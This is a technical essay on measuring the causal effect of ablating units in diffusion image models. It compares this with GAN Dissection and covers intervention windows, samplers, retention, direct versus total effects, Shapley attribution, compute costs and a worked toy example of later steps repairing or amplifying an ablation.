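# Measuring What a Unit Does in a Diffusion Model: Timestep Dependence and Self-Correction

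## What ablating a unit shows in a GAN, and how a diffusion model differs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model both use a neural network to turn random numbers into an image. A GAN does this in a single pass. The random numbers enter the first layer, each later layer transforms the output of the one before, and the last layer outputs the image. A diffusion model starts from an array of pure noise and runs its network many times, removing some of the noise each time, until an image remains.

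A *unit* is any small internal component of a GAN or diffusion model, such as a channel, neuron or attention head, that a researcher can switch off or change. A unit that becomes active wherever a tree appears in the image may help produce the tree, or may only be correlated with it. Researchers can't tell which by observing the unit, but they can find out through *ablation*. They force the unit's activation to zero or some neutral value, generate the image again, and compare the two images. This is fairly straightforward in a GAN. The comparison is much harder to interpret in a diffusion model, because the network runs again, often dozens of times, after the run in which the researcher intervened.

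### Dissecting a GAN

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, worked out the procedure for GANs. They studied Progressive GANs trained on photographs of one scene type at a time: churches, kitchens, bedrooms, conference rooms and so on. They cut the generator $G$ at one layer and wrote it as two functions in sequence:

$$\mathbf{x} = G(\mathbf{z}) = f(h(\mathbf{z})), \qquad \mathbf{r} = h(\mathbf{z})$$

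The vector $\mathbf{z}$ is the random input, $h$ is the network up to the cut, $\mathbf{r}$ is the output of the layer at the cut, and $f$ is the rest of the network. The representation $\mathbf{r}$ is a stack of small grids, one per channel, and each channel counts as a unit. The layer used in most of the experiments has 512 units. Since $f$ computes the whole image from $\mathbf{r}$, the information that decides whether a tree appears must be in $\mathbf{r}$. Nobody knew how the network encodes that information, and in particular whether a handful of units carry most of it.

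The first step is to measure how well a unit's activation correlates with an object class. A separate segmentation network labels every pixel of the generated image with a class. The researchers enlarge the unit's grid to the size of the image, mark where its activation exceeds a threshold, and compare the marked region with, say, the tree pixels. They score the match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the area that either one covers, with both areas averaged over many images. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. Units that match objects are most common in the middle of the network. The first layer has almost none, layers 4 to 7 have many, and units from layer 10 on match materials, edges and colours.

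A match of this kind is still only a correlation, so the next stage intervenes. Take a set of units $U$ and a set of grid locations $P$. Ablation sets the activations of $U$ at $P$ to zero. *Insertion* sets them to a constant $\mathbf{k}$, the average activation of those units at places where the object is present. Everything else in $\mathbf{r}$ stays as it was, and $f$ then produces two altered images:

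$$\mathbf{x}_a = f(\mathbf{0}, \mathbf{r}_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i = f(\mathbf{k}, \mathbf{r}_{\text{rest}})$$

If $\mathbf{s}_c(\mathbf{x})$ marks where class $c$ appears in an image, the *average causal effect* of the units on that class is

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z},P}[\mathbf{s}_c(\mathbf{x}_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z},P}[\mathbf{s}_c(\mathbf{x}_a)]$$

The effect is how much more of the object appears with the units forced on than with them forced off, averaged over random inputs and locations. To compare rare classes with common ones, Bau and colleagues divide $\mathbf{s}_c$ by its average over unmodified images. An effect of 1 then means that this difference equals the object's usual share of the image.

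Objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so the researchers need to find a good set of units. They can't test every set, because there are more than $10^{35}$ ways to pick 20 units from 512. Instead, they relax the problem by giving each unit a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to raise the average causal effect, with a penalty that keeps the set small. The 20 units with the highest numbers form the set.

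### What the ablations did

In a GAN trained on conference rooms, Bau and colleagues ablated 20 of the 512 units for each of five object classes and counted how many of the object's pixels disappeared over 1,000 random images. This compares unmodified images with ablated ones, so it covers only the "off" half of the formula above. Most of the people, curtains and windows vanished. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared completely. The type of scene also mattered: windows were about as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. The researchers suspect, though the ablations do not test this, that an object is easy to remove when the training images include scenes both with and without it. Nearly every conference room has chairs, so the generator may never have learned to produce one without them.

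Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the same approach to trees in a generator of church images. Removing 20 tree units eliminated more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects in place. Where a tree had hidden part of a building, the generator filled in that part.

The clearest evidence that the choice of units matters comes from image defects. By looking at the images that activated each unit most, a person could find 20 units associated with visible artifacts in about ten minutes. Bau and colleagues ablated those 20 and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are closer. FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas ablating 20 randomly chosen units left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired image to the original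 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% for the random ablation. The FID test used 10,000 images with high activations on the artifact units, so an ordinary sample would presumably improve less.

All the object measurements also depend on the segmentation network, which can mislabel images that look unlike its training photographs. The researchers saw this with an older GAN that generated distorted bedrooms. An ablation that damages an image badly enough could cause the same error.

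### Correction inside a single pass

Insertion worked less reliably than ablation. Bau and colleagues switched on the same 20 door units at one location in various church scenes. On a building, a door usually appeared where one was plausible, with a size, orientation and style that suited the wall. Nothing appeared in the sky or on a tree. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a veto by later layers.

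To see what happened to the door, the researchers traced the change through the network. The effect of the same intervention at layer 4 grew through the following layers and peaked at layer 12. In the final layers, it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. The layers after the intervention can therefore amplify or suppress a change, depending on the context. The researchers did not determine how they suppress it.

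GANs and diffusion models both correct some of the effect of an intervention. In a GAN, ablating units can have a weak effect because later layers cancel the change, even when the units do contribute to the image. But this cancelling happens in a single pass through a fixed stack of layers, and a researcher can trace it from one layer to the next.

### Why attribution was simple

The effect of ablating a unit is easy to define in a GAN because the generator runs once per image. A change to the unit passes through only the remaining layers before it reaches the image. The unit's activation is also computed just once, so after picking a layer, the researcher has only one moment at which to replace it.

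The random input is a single vector $\mathbf{z}$, 512 numbers long in the Progressive GAN. If the researcher generates the image from the same $\mathbf{z}$ with and without the ablation, nothing else differs between the two runs, so the ablation caused every changed pixel. The researcher can then average over many $\mathbf{z}$ to learn how the units behave in general.

Bau and colleagues chose the 20 window units once for that class and generator, and used the same units for every image. We can therefore speak of "the window units" in a GAN, even if the size of their effect varies with the scene.

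### How a diffusion model makes an image

The training of a diffusion model begins with a real image $x_0$ and mixes Gaussian noise into it. In the notation of Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, the noisy version at level $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest, $t = T$. (Other papers write $\bar\alpha_t$ for the same quantity and give $\alpha_t$ another meaning, which causes a good deal of confusion.) The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$ that went into it.

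DDPM, the model introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), uses one set of weights for all $T = 1000$ noise levels and takes the level $t$ as an extra input. A unit in such a network is therefore present at every level, but its input at $t = 900$, where the image is almost all noise, has little in common with its input at $t = 10$.

Generation goes in the opposite direction. It starts by drawing $x_T$ as pure noise, then runs the network repeatedly, each time on a slightly less noisy state. Each run is a *denoising step*. Because $t$ counts down, the steps with high $t$ come first, so "early" means high noise and "late" means low noise.

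At any step, the predicted noise also implies an estimate of the finished image. Solving the mixing equation for $x_0$, with the network's prediction in place of the true noise, gives the *predicted clean image*:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

This estimate is poor at the first steps because little of any image is visible through the noise. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the noise is strong enough, even an ideal denoiser returns something close to the average of the training images. The estimate sharpens in later steps. When Ho and colleagues displayed it during sampling, large-scale features appeared first and details last.

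Rather than jump straight to this estimate, the process moves part of the way. The update that Song and colleagues derived, usually called the DDIM update after their paper, has three terms, and the labels are theirs:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}} \underbrace{\left(\frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\right)}_{\text{predicted } x_0} + \underbrace{\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}_{\text{direction pointing to } x_t} + \underbrace{\sigma_t \epsilon_t}_{\text{random noise}}$$

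The predicted $x_0$ is the estimate from above. The direction pointing to $x_t$ puts back some of the noise the network just predicted, because the next state should still be noisy, but less so than $x_t$. The random noise is newly sampled, and $\sigma_t$ sets its amount.

For example, let $\alpha_t = 0.25$, $\alpha_{t-1} = 0.36$ and $\sigma_t = 0$. The current state is 0.5 times the predicted clean image plus about 0.87 times the predicted noise. The next state is 0.6 times the same image plus 0.8 times the same noise. The step changes the proportions of the mixture, and the network then makes a new prediction from the new mixture. At the last step $\alpha_0 = 1$, so the noise terms drop out and the predicted clean image becomes the output.

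If a researcher ablates a unit during one of these steps, the predicted noise changes. Because the predicted noise appears in both of the first two terms, the next state changes too, and every later run of the network starts from an altered input. The ablated activation therefore feeds into the later layers, as it does in a GAN, but it also affects the whole network again through the altered state.

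The repetition is also slow. Song and colleagues estimated that generating 50,000 images of 32×32 pixels took about 20 hours with DDPM and under a minute with a GAN on the same graphics card. Their update can skip noise levels and reaches comparable quality in 20 to 100 steps. Text-to-image models have since moved largely to a related formulation called flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction in which the state should move, instead of the noise. These models still take many steps. The open model FLUX Dev uses 50 by default, according to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026). At each step, another open model, SD3.5 Large, evaluates its network once with the text prompt and once without it, then combines the two results. Anyone who ablates a unit in that model has to decide whether to do it in both evaluations.

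### Step, seed and sampler

The effect of a unit in a diffusion model thus depends on choices that do not exist for a GAN. One is the set of denoising steps at which to ablate the unit, called the *intervention window*. With 50 steps, a unit has 50 activations per image, and there are 1,275 possible windows even if the steps must be consecutive.

A GAN-style list of "the 20 window units" also seems unlikely to hold for every denoising step. *SharedSAE* (2026) examines this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a few active, more interpretable features. The features that best represented a concept changed during denoising. In one block of the network, the average overlap between the top-five sets fell from 0.746 to 0.485, and the other three blocks showed the same trend. For concepts such as "train" and "horse", features in an earlier block were active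 at first and then faded, while features in a later block took over. This is evidence about which features represent a concept, but showing which ones produce it requires an ablation.

The *seed* is the set of random numbers behind an image. It plays the same role as $\mathbf{z}$ but can be far larger. The starting noise alone has as many numbers as the image, or 196,608 for a 256×256 colour picture. DDPM then adds fresh noise after every step except the last, so a 1,000-step run uses 1,000 arrays of that size. Song and colleagues point out that with DDPM, the same starting noise $x_T$ leads to highly diverse images. A researcher who fixed only $x_T$ and compared runs with and without an ablation could easily mistake a difference in the later noise for an effect of the unit.

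Which random draws the seed must fix depends on the *sampler*, the rule that turns the network's prediction into the next, less noisy state. In the update above, $\sigma_t$ determines the sampler. If $\sigma_t = 0$ at every step, no new noise is added, so the starting noise alone determines the image. This is the deterministic DDIM sampler, which corresponds to solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE). A particular positive value of $\sigma_t$ gives DDPM, which is stochastic, and the continuous version of such a sampler is a stochastic differential equation (SDE). Values in between are also allowed. With the deterministic sampler, as with a GAN, there is only one random input to hold fixed.

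Changing the sampler or the number of steps doesn't require retraining. Song and colleagues ran the same trained network with both samplers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With 10 steps, the deterministic sampler reached an FID of 13.36 and the DDPM setting 41.07; with 1,000 steps, the figures were 4.04 and 4.73. Image quality differed between the samplers, especially when there were few steps. The measured effect of an ablation can also depend on these choices, particularly because stochastic samplers, as Karras and colleagues explain, tend to correct errors from earlier steps. A researcher who reports an effect therefore has to name the sampler and the number of steps.

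## Defining the effect to be measured

In a diffusion model, a phrase like "the effect of unit 37 on trees" could describe many different measurements, and some can show an effect when others show none.

*DifFRACT* (2026) gives an example from FLUX.1 schnell, a text-to-image model that generates an image in four steps. The researchers found a group of internal features associated with watercolor style and suppressed it while the model generated a cat in watercolor. Suppressing the features at the early steps removed the style, but suppressing them at the late steps left an image that looked identical to the original. This is a single prompt, so it is little evidence of how common the pattern is. Still, the effect of these features depended on when they were suppressed, so a definition of the effect must specify the timesteps.

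### The effect as a function of six choices

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the field's standard formula for the effect of an intervention. The researcher runs the model once normally and once with the activations of chosen components replaced, letting the rest of the computation proceed. The effect is the difference in some metric between the two runs, averaged over prompts.

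In a diffusion model, "the rest of the computation" includes every later denoising step, and the average must cover seeds as well as prompts. We can write the effect of unit $u$ as

$$\Delta_u(W, D, S, N, C, m) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C,\ \omega \sim D}\Big[\, m(x_0) - m(x_0^{u,W}) \,\Big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the finished image for prompt $c$ and seed $\omega$, and $x_0^{u,W}$ is the image from the same prompt and seed with the unit ablated at every step in the window $W$. A positive effect means the unit increases whatever $m$ measures.

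| Choice | Question it settles |
|---|---|
| Intervention window $W$ | At which steps does the image depend on the unit? |
| Seed distribution $D$ | Is this the effect on one image, or on a typical image? |
| Sampler $S$ | How does a changed prediction alter the next state, and does fresh noise follow? |
| Step count $N$ | How many later network runs can respond to the change? |
| Prompt set $C$ | For which requests does the effect hold? |
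| Outcome measure $m$ | An effect on what? |

The definition of "ablated" also needs to include the replacement value, which can be zero or some neutral activation. Bau and colleagues forced GAN units *on* with a single constant, but this is harder in a diffusion model. *SharedSAE* found that the size of feature activations changes strongly during denoising, so each step would probably need a different constant.

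In statistics, an *estimand* is the exact quantity that a method targets. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that without a stated estimand and a stated class of interventions, words like "mechanism" and "feature" refer to different things in different papers. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes this concrete by writing each reported score as an average over declared distributions of inputs and interventions. On this view, two researchers who ablate the same unit in different timestep windows are estimating different quantities, so their results can differ without either being wrong.

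The step count matters even when the weights stay the same. In *ReState*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) studied how to remove objects from photographs with few-step distilled models, which developers train from slower models to produce images in about one to four steps. At the first step, they nudged the predicted clean image itself, rather than a unit, towards the background. They then let sampling continue and measured how much closer the result came to the scene without the object. The effect roughly halved each time the step count doubled, from 0.0251 with four steps to 0.0122 with eight and 0.0059 with sixteen, on a scale where 1 is the full difference between the scene with and without the object. The model was built for four steps or fewer, so the longer runs are outside its normal use, and other models may not show the same halving.

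The measured effect also depends on the seed. When *SharedSAE* ranked features by their relevance to a concept, the rankings varied more between seeds than those from a similar method that used a single denoising step, probably because seed-dependent variation accumulates over 50 steps, according to the paper. Its experiments therefore average over several seeds. With a stochastic sampler, a researcher can also fix the state $x_t$ and average only over the noise that comes later. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) studies the influence of training data using the distribution of finished images that can still arise from a given state. A unit could be studied similarly by measuring how ablating it at that step shifts the distribution.

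The outcome measure can change which units look important. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) zeroed selected channels at all layers and steps in models that process text and image in two parallel streams. Zeroing the top-ranked channels of either stream reduced the match between image and prompt by a similar amount, but image quality fell more when the channels were in the image stream.

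Asiaee found that the choice of measure matters more when interventions are stronger. In tests of simplified versions of a small digit classifier, three measures of agreement with the original gave statistically indistinguishable results under mild interventions. Under strong interventions, two of the measures gave 0.674 and 0.578, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Ablating a unit at all 50 steps is presumably a strong intervention.

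### Immediate effect, terminal effect and retention

The *immediate effect* of an ablation is the change it makes to the prediction or the state at the step where the researcher applies it. The *terminal effect* is the change that remains in the finished image. *Retention* is the size of the terminal effect divided by the size of the immediate effect.

For small changes, *SharedSAE* gives a formula that connects the two. Number the steps $0$ to $N-1$ in the order they run, and let $U_k$ be the change that an intervention makes to the state at step $k$. The change in the finished image is then approximately

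$$\delta x_{\text{final}} \approx J_{N-1} J_{N-2} \cdots J_{k+1}\, U_k$$

where $J_j$ is the Jacobian of step $j$, the matrix that describes how a small change in the step's input alters its output. Each later step multiplies the change by its own matrix, and a matrix can shrink some directions while stretching others. Retention therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as on the step. Two units ablated at the same step can have quite different retention.

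Retention also depends on which immediate change is the denominator. Take the example from the previous section, a deterministic step from $\alpha_t = 0.25$ to $\alpha_{t-1} = 0.36$, and suppose an ablation changes the predicted noise by $\delta$. The predicted clean image then changes by $-1.73\,\delta$, but the next state changes by only $-0.24\,\delta$, because the update adds back some of the predicted noise. If the finished image differs by $0.3\,\delta$ in size, retention is 0.17 relative to the predicted clean image and 1.25 relative to the next state. The same effect on the finished image therefore looks like repair by the first measure and amplification by the second.

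Rescaling the state solves this. The next state contains the image at $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$ of its final strength, so a change of $0.24\,\delta$ in that state corresponds to $0.40\,\delta$ at the scale of the finished image, and retention is 0.75. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the state as the clean image plus noise, without scaling down the image. In that notation, if later predictions do not respond to a change, it reaches the end at its original size. A retention of 1 is then the boundary between repair and amplification, at least for a deterministic sampler.

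To measure retention, Lee and colleagues moved the predicted clean image a tenth of the way towards the true background at one step, then let sampling finish. The ratio did not depend on how far they moved the prediction, and its median was 1.38 for a four-step model and 0.30 for a 50-step one. They again changed a prediction rather than a unit, and their ratio compares only the sizes of changes, not their content. An ablation could change the pixels a lot without changing the number of trees, so a researcher interested in trees needs $\Delta_u$ as well as retention.

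### Total and direct effects

Causal analysis can separate what an intervention does by itself from how the rest of the system responds. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied this distinction to the layers of a language model. The *total effect* of changing a component is the change in the output when everything downstream can react. The *direct effect* is the change in the output when the researcher holds every other component at its value from the unmodified run, so the intervention can act only through paths that bypass them. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which can be small because later layers compensate.

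McGrath and colleagues note that diffusion models fit this framework if the sources of noise become extra external variables.

To carry the definitions over from layers to steps, treat each later run of the network as a downstream component. $\Delta_u$ is then a total effect. For the direct effect, hold all the later noise predictions at their values from the unmodified run and let the sampler do its arithmetic on the altered state. The deterministic update from the previous section is linear in the state and the predicted noise, so the total change in the image splits exactly into two parts:

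$$\delta x_0 = \underbrace{\frac{\delta x_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \frac{b_s}{\sqrt{\alpha_{s-1}}}\, \delta\epsilon_s}_{\text{response of later steps}}, \qquad b_s = \sqrt{1-\alpha_{s-1}} - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{s-1}(1-\alpha_s)}{\alpha_s}}$$

The ablation happens at step $t$, $\delta\epsilon_s$ is the resulting change in the predicted noise at a later step $s$, and $b_s$ is the weight of the predicted noise in the update. The direct part is the rescaled change from the example above, $0.40\,\delta$ in size. The later steps repair the change if their response points mostly against the direct part, so that the image changes less than it otherwise would, and amplify it if their response points the same way. The calculation uses only the saved predictions from both runs, so it needs no extra network passes.

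This split applies to the image as an array of numbers. Many text-to-image models denoise a compressed version of the image and decode it at the end, and for those the split applies to the compressed version. It does not apply to a tree count or a classifier score, because those are not linear in the pixels. The direct part alone also doesn't correspond to an image the model would ever produce, so it makes little sense to run a segmentation network on it.

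### Why single-step effects do not add up

For very small interventions, the effects of changing a unit at each step separately can be added up to estimate the effect of changing it at every step. *SharedSAE* shows that this sum is correct to a first approximation, with an error that grows with the square of the intervention's strength. An ablation sets an activation to zero, which is often a large change, so the sum may be inaccurate for ablations.

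Suppose a unit can produce a tree by acting at either of two steps. Let $m$ be 1 if the image contains a tree and 0 otherwise. Ablating the unit at one step has an effect of 0, because the tree is still produced at the other. Ablating it at both has an effect of 1. The single-step effects sum to 0, so a researcher who measured only those would conclude that the unit plays no part in producing the tree. If the unit must instead act at both steps to produce the tree, each single-step ablation has an effect of 1 and the sum is 2, although ablating both steps together still has an effect of only 1.

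Philosophers call the case where either cause is enough *overdetermination*. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so neither throw made a difference by itself. Mueller cautioned that nobody had yet demonstrated such complete redundancy among components of language models. Partial overlap seems more likely in diffusion models too, and it is enough to make the sum wrong.

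Lee and colleagues found that the effects of intervening at single steps don't add up to the effect of intervening at all of them. They corrected the predicted clean image towards the background at different subsets of the first three steps of a four-step model. They scored the result by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the filled-in region is closer to the true background. Correcting only the first, second or third step gained 1.35, 2.68 or 2.97 dB, respectively. These gains sum to 7.00 dB, but correcting all three steps gained only 3.25 dB. The sum is too large here because correcting the second or third step alone already provides most of the improvement.

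Decibels are logarithmic, so the gains might not add up even if the corrections were independent. But the reductions don't add up in squared error either. Converting the average scores gives reductions of about 27%, 46% and 50% for the single steps, which sum to more than 100%, and about 53% for all three steps together.

*Shapley values* would give each step a share that does add up. For step $k$ out of $N$, the Shapley value is

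$$\phi_k = \sum_{A \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\} \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|A|!\,(N-|A|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[\Delta_u(A \cup \{k\}) - \Delta_u(A)\big]$$

This is the extra effect of adding step $k$ to the window, averaged over every order in which the researcher could add the steps one at a time. In the tree example, each step gets 1/2 and the total is 1. The values are the same whether either step alone is enough or both are necessary, so the researcher should also report the effect of each step alone and of both together.

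The formula requires the effect of every subset of steps, which means $2^4 = 16$ subsets for four steps and $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, for fifty. Lee and colleagues corrected three steps, and even their results lack one of the eight subsets, the one containing only the first and third steps.

### What the measurement costs

Ablating a unit at one step at a time takes much less computation than testing every subset of steps, but still a lot. An example is one layer of 512 units, the size that Bau and colleagues studied, tested with 100 seeds and one prompt. In a GAN, each ablation takes one network pass. In a diffusion model, the researcher can save the states of the unmodified run and restart from the step of the ablation. With four steps, ablating at the first, second, third and fourth takes 4, 3, 2 and 1 passes, or 10 in total for each unit and seed.

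| Generator | Passes per unit and seed | Passes for 512 units and 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | 1 | 51,200 |
| Diffusion model, 4 steps | 10 | 512,000 |
| Diffusion model, 50 steps | 1,275 | 65,280,000 |

On an A100 graphics card, Lee and colleagues generated an image in 0.247 seconds with a four-step model and in 2.50 seconds with a 50-step model that also ran an object-removal method. Each pass therefore took roughly 0.05 to 0.06 seconds. At this speed, the four-step sweep would take about 9 hours on one card and the 50-step sweep about 38 days.

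A hundred seeds don't give much precision either. For an outcome between 0 and 1, each difference between an unmodified and an ablated image lies between −1 and 1. The bound that Asiaee uses for a fixed number of samples $n$ then gives a margin of error of

$$\varepsilon = 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2n}}$$

where $\eta$ is the accepted probability of error. With 100 seeds and $\eta = 0.05$, the margin is ±0.27. A researcher who scans 512 units and picks the best also has to allow for lucky results. Dividing $\eta$ by 512, a standard correction, widens the margin to ±0.45.

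These are worst-case figures. If most of the differences are close to zero, intervals that adapt to the observed variance can be far narrower. In Asiaee's tests on the language model GPT-2 Small, such intervals cut the margin from about 0.070 to 0.005 with 2,000 samples. Still, 100 seeds are better for finding units with large effects than for ranking units with small ones.

### Cheaper designs

The researcher can save passes by ablating over coarse windows. If 50 steps are divided into five blocks of ten and the unit is ablated throughout one block at a time, each unit and seed takes 50 + 40 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 150 passes, instead of 1,275 for a single-step sweep. Ablating a block also reveals redundancy between the steps inside it, which single-step ablation misses. Ablating one block at a time still misses redundancy between blocks, but five blocks have only 32 subsets, so computing exact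 Shapley values is feasible. Runs with the same ablations in their first blocks can share those passes, so all 32 subsets take 570 passes per unit and seed, less than half as many as the single-step sweep.

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) used a similar grouping to explain a fraud-detection network that reads a customer's past transactions in order. It merged the older transactions into one block when their combined importance fell below a threshold, and computed separate Shapley values for the recent ones. Old transactions usually mattered little, but early denoising steps can matter a great deal, as the watercolor example shows, so it would be risky to merge them without testing first.

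Gradients can reduce the number of units to test. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of replacing an activation $h$ with $\tilde h$ as

$$m(\text{replaced}) - m(\text{original}) \approx (\tilde h - h)^{\top} \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

In a language model, two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component at once. Ablation to zero needs only one forward pass, because the second supplies the replacement values. In a 50-step diffusion model, the researcher would generate each image once and then propagate the gradient back through all 50 steps. For 100 seeds, this takes 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward network passes and gives estimates for every unit at every step. However, the computer has to store or recompute the activations of all 50 steps, and $m$ must be differentiable, so it could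 be a classifier's score but not a count of labelled pixels.

The estimate is a straight-line approximation, and Kramár and colleagues found that it can miss important components in two ways. Sometimes a component feeds into a saturated attention weight, where the gradient is close to zero even though fully replacing the component would change the output. In other cases, the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, so a small error in one can make the estimated total far too small. Cancellation is a particular concern in a diffusion model if later steps repair much of the change. The estimate can also miss redundant steps. In the tree example, a small change at either step would leave the tree in place, so the gradient would probably be close to zero at both.

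Kramár and colleagues therefore use the gradient only as a filter. They rank the components by the size of their estimated effects, then work down the list, intervening on each component to remove false positives. To look for important components that the filter missed, they intervene on random subsets of the rest. If these subsets have little effect, the filter is unlikely to have missed a component with a large effect.

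The same procedure would make the 50-step case manageable. Testing the 20 highest-ranked units with real ablations over five blocks and 100 seeds takes 300,000 passes, or about four hours at the speed above. The researcher should use new seeds, because these units may have ranked highly on the first set partly by chance.

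## How later denoising steps repair or amplify an ablation

The denoising steps after an ablation can remove almost all of the change it made or enlarge it until the result is a different image. This doesn't require a special repair mechanism in the network, because both outcomes occur even with an ideal denoiser and a dataset of two numbers, a case that can be calculated by hand.

### A dataset of two numbers

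Suppose each training "image" is a single number, +1 or −1 with equal probability. A noisy version is $x = x_0 + \sigma n$, where $n$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ is the noise level. (This $\sigma$ is not the $\sigma_t$ of the DDIM update, which sets the amount of fresh noise.)

The ideal denoiser returns the average of the clean values that could have produced $x$, weighted by how probable each one is. Given $x$, the value +1 is $e^{2x/\sigma^2}$ times as probable as −1, so the average is

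$$D(x,\sigma) = \frac{e^{2x/\sigma^2} - 1}{e^{2x/\sigma^2} + 1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

*Score Shocks* (Sarkar, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for two Gaussian clusters, which become this dataset when their width shrinks to zero. When the noise is strong, $D$ is close to 0 for most states. When the noise is weak, it is close to +1 or −1 unless $x$ is very near 0.

Let the noise level run through 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which makes four denoising steps. Each step computes

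$$x' = r\,x + (1-r)\,D(x,\sigma)$$

where $r$ is the ratio of the new noise level to the old. This is the deterministic DDIM update, with the state divided by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ so that the clean value keeps its full size throughout. The ratio is 0.5 for the first three steps and 0 for the last, so the output is simply the last prediction.

Suppose a unit contributes 0.3 to $D$ at the first step, and a researcher ablates it there. This lowers the next state by $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$, and the remaining steps run normally. The table shows the trajectories from two starting points, with and without the ablation.

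| Noise level | From 2.0, unmodified | From 2.0, ablated | From 0.1, unmodified | From 0.1, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1.231 | 1.081 | 0.062 | −0.088 |
| 0.5 | 1.037 | 0.937 | 0.062 | −0.087 |
| 0.25 | 1.018 | 0.968 | 0.154 | −0.212 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 | −0.998 |

With a starting value of 2.0, the difference between the two runs shrinks from 0.15 to 0.10 to 0.05 and then to almost zero, because both states are far on the positive side and the denoiser returns nearly +1 for both. The later steps therefore repair the ablation, and retention is about 0.

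When the state starts at 0.1, the same ablation pushes it across zero. The difference stays at 0.15 for one step, grows to 0.37 and ends at 1.98. The output changes from about +0.99 to −1.00, and retention is about 13.

The outcome also depends on the step at which the researcher ablates the unit. The next table shows how far the output falls when the ablation removes 0.3 from $D$ at one step only.

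| Step ablated | Starting from 2.0 | Starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First ($\sigma = 2$) | 0.00 | 1.98 |
| Second ($\sigma = 1$) | 0.00 | 1.98 |
| Third ($\sigma = 0.5$) | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Last ($\sigma = 0.25$) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the ablation happens at the last step, the full 0.3 remains in both cases because there are no later steps to repair or amplify it. A unit can seem to matter only at the end of sampling, even if it contributes the same amount at every step.

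An average over seeds hides large differences between individual runs. Suppose the starting points are data values plus noise of standard deviation 2. About 4% of them lie between 0 and 0.24, and ablating the unit at the first step changes the sign of the output for all of these. Most of the other outputs barely move. The average change is about 0.08, which corresponds to a retention of 0.56, but few individual runs have a retention close to that. With 100 seeds, nearly all of the measured effect would come from about four images.

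### The gain of one step

To see when a step repairs a change, differentiate the update with respect to $x$. A small change in the state is multiplied by

$$g = r + (1-r)\,\frac{\operatorname{sech}^2(x/\sigma^2)}{\sigma^2}$$

We call $g$ the *gain* of the step. The function $\operatorname{sech}^2(u) = 1-\tanh^2(u)$ is 1 at $u = 0$ and falls towards 0 on both sides.

The first term is the part of the old state that the step keeps. The second comes from the denoiser's response, and the fraction in it is the slope of $D$. If this slope is 1, then $g = 1$ whatever the value of $r$, and the change keeps its original size. The step repairs the change if the slope is below 1 and amplifies it if the slope is above 1.

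This fits the previous section's definition of a direct effect, which holds the later noise predictions fixed. The predicted noise is $(x-D)/\sigma$, so it stays fixed exactly when $D$ moves as much as $x$ does. If $D$ stays fixed, the change shrinks by a factor of $r$ instead.

The slope is never more than $1/\sigma^2$, so no step with a noise level above 1 can amplify a change in this example. Below 1, amplification is possible, but only for states close enough to zero:

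$$|x| < \sigma^2 \operatorname{arcosh}(1/\sigma)$$

At $\sigma = 0.5$, this range runs from −0.33 to 0.33, and the slope at its centre is 4. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the range narrows to ±0.13 and the slope at its centre rises to 16. As the noise falls, fewer states are sensitive to a change, but the states near the centre become more sensitive.

Far from zero, the slope is almost 0 and the gain is close to $r$. Over several steps, the product of these ratios is the last noise level divided by the first. A change made at noise level 1 therefore shrinks to about a quarter of its size by level 0.25, regardless of how many steps the sampler takes.

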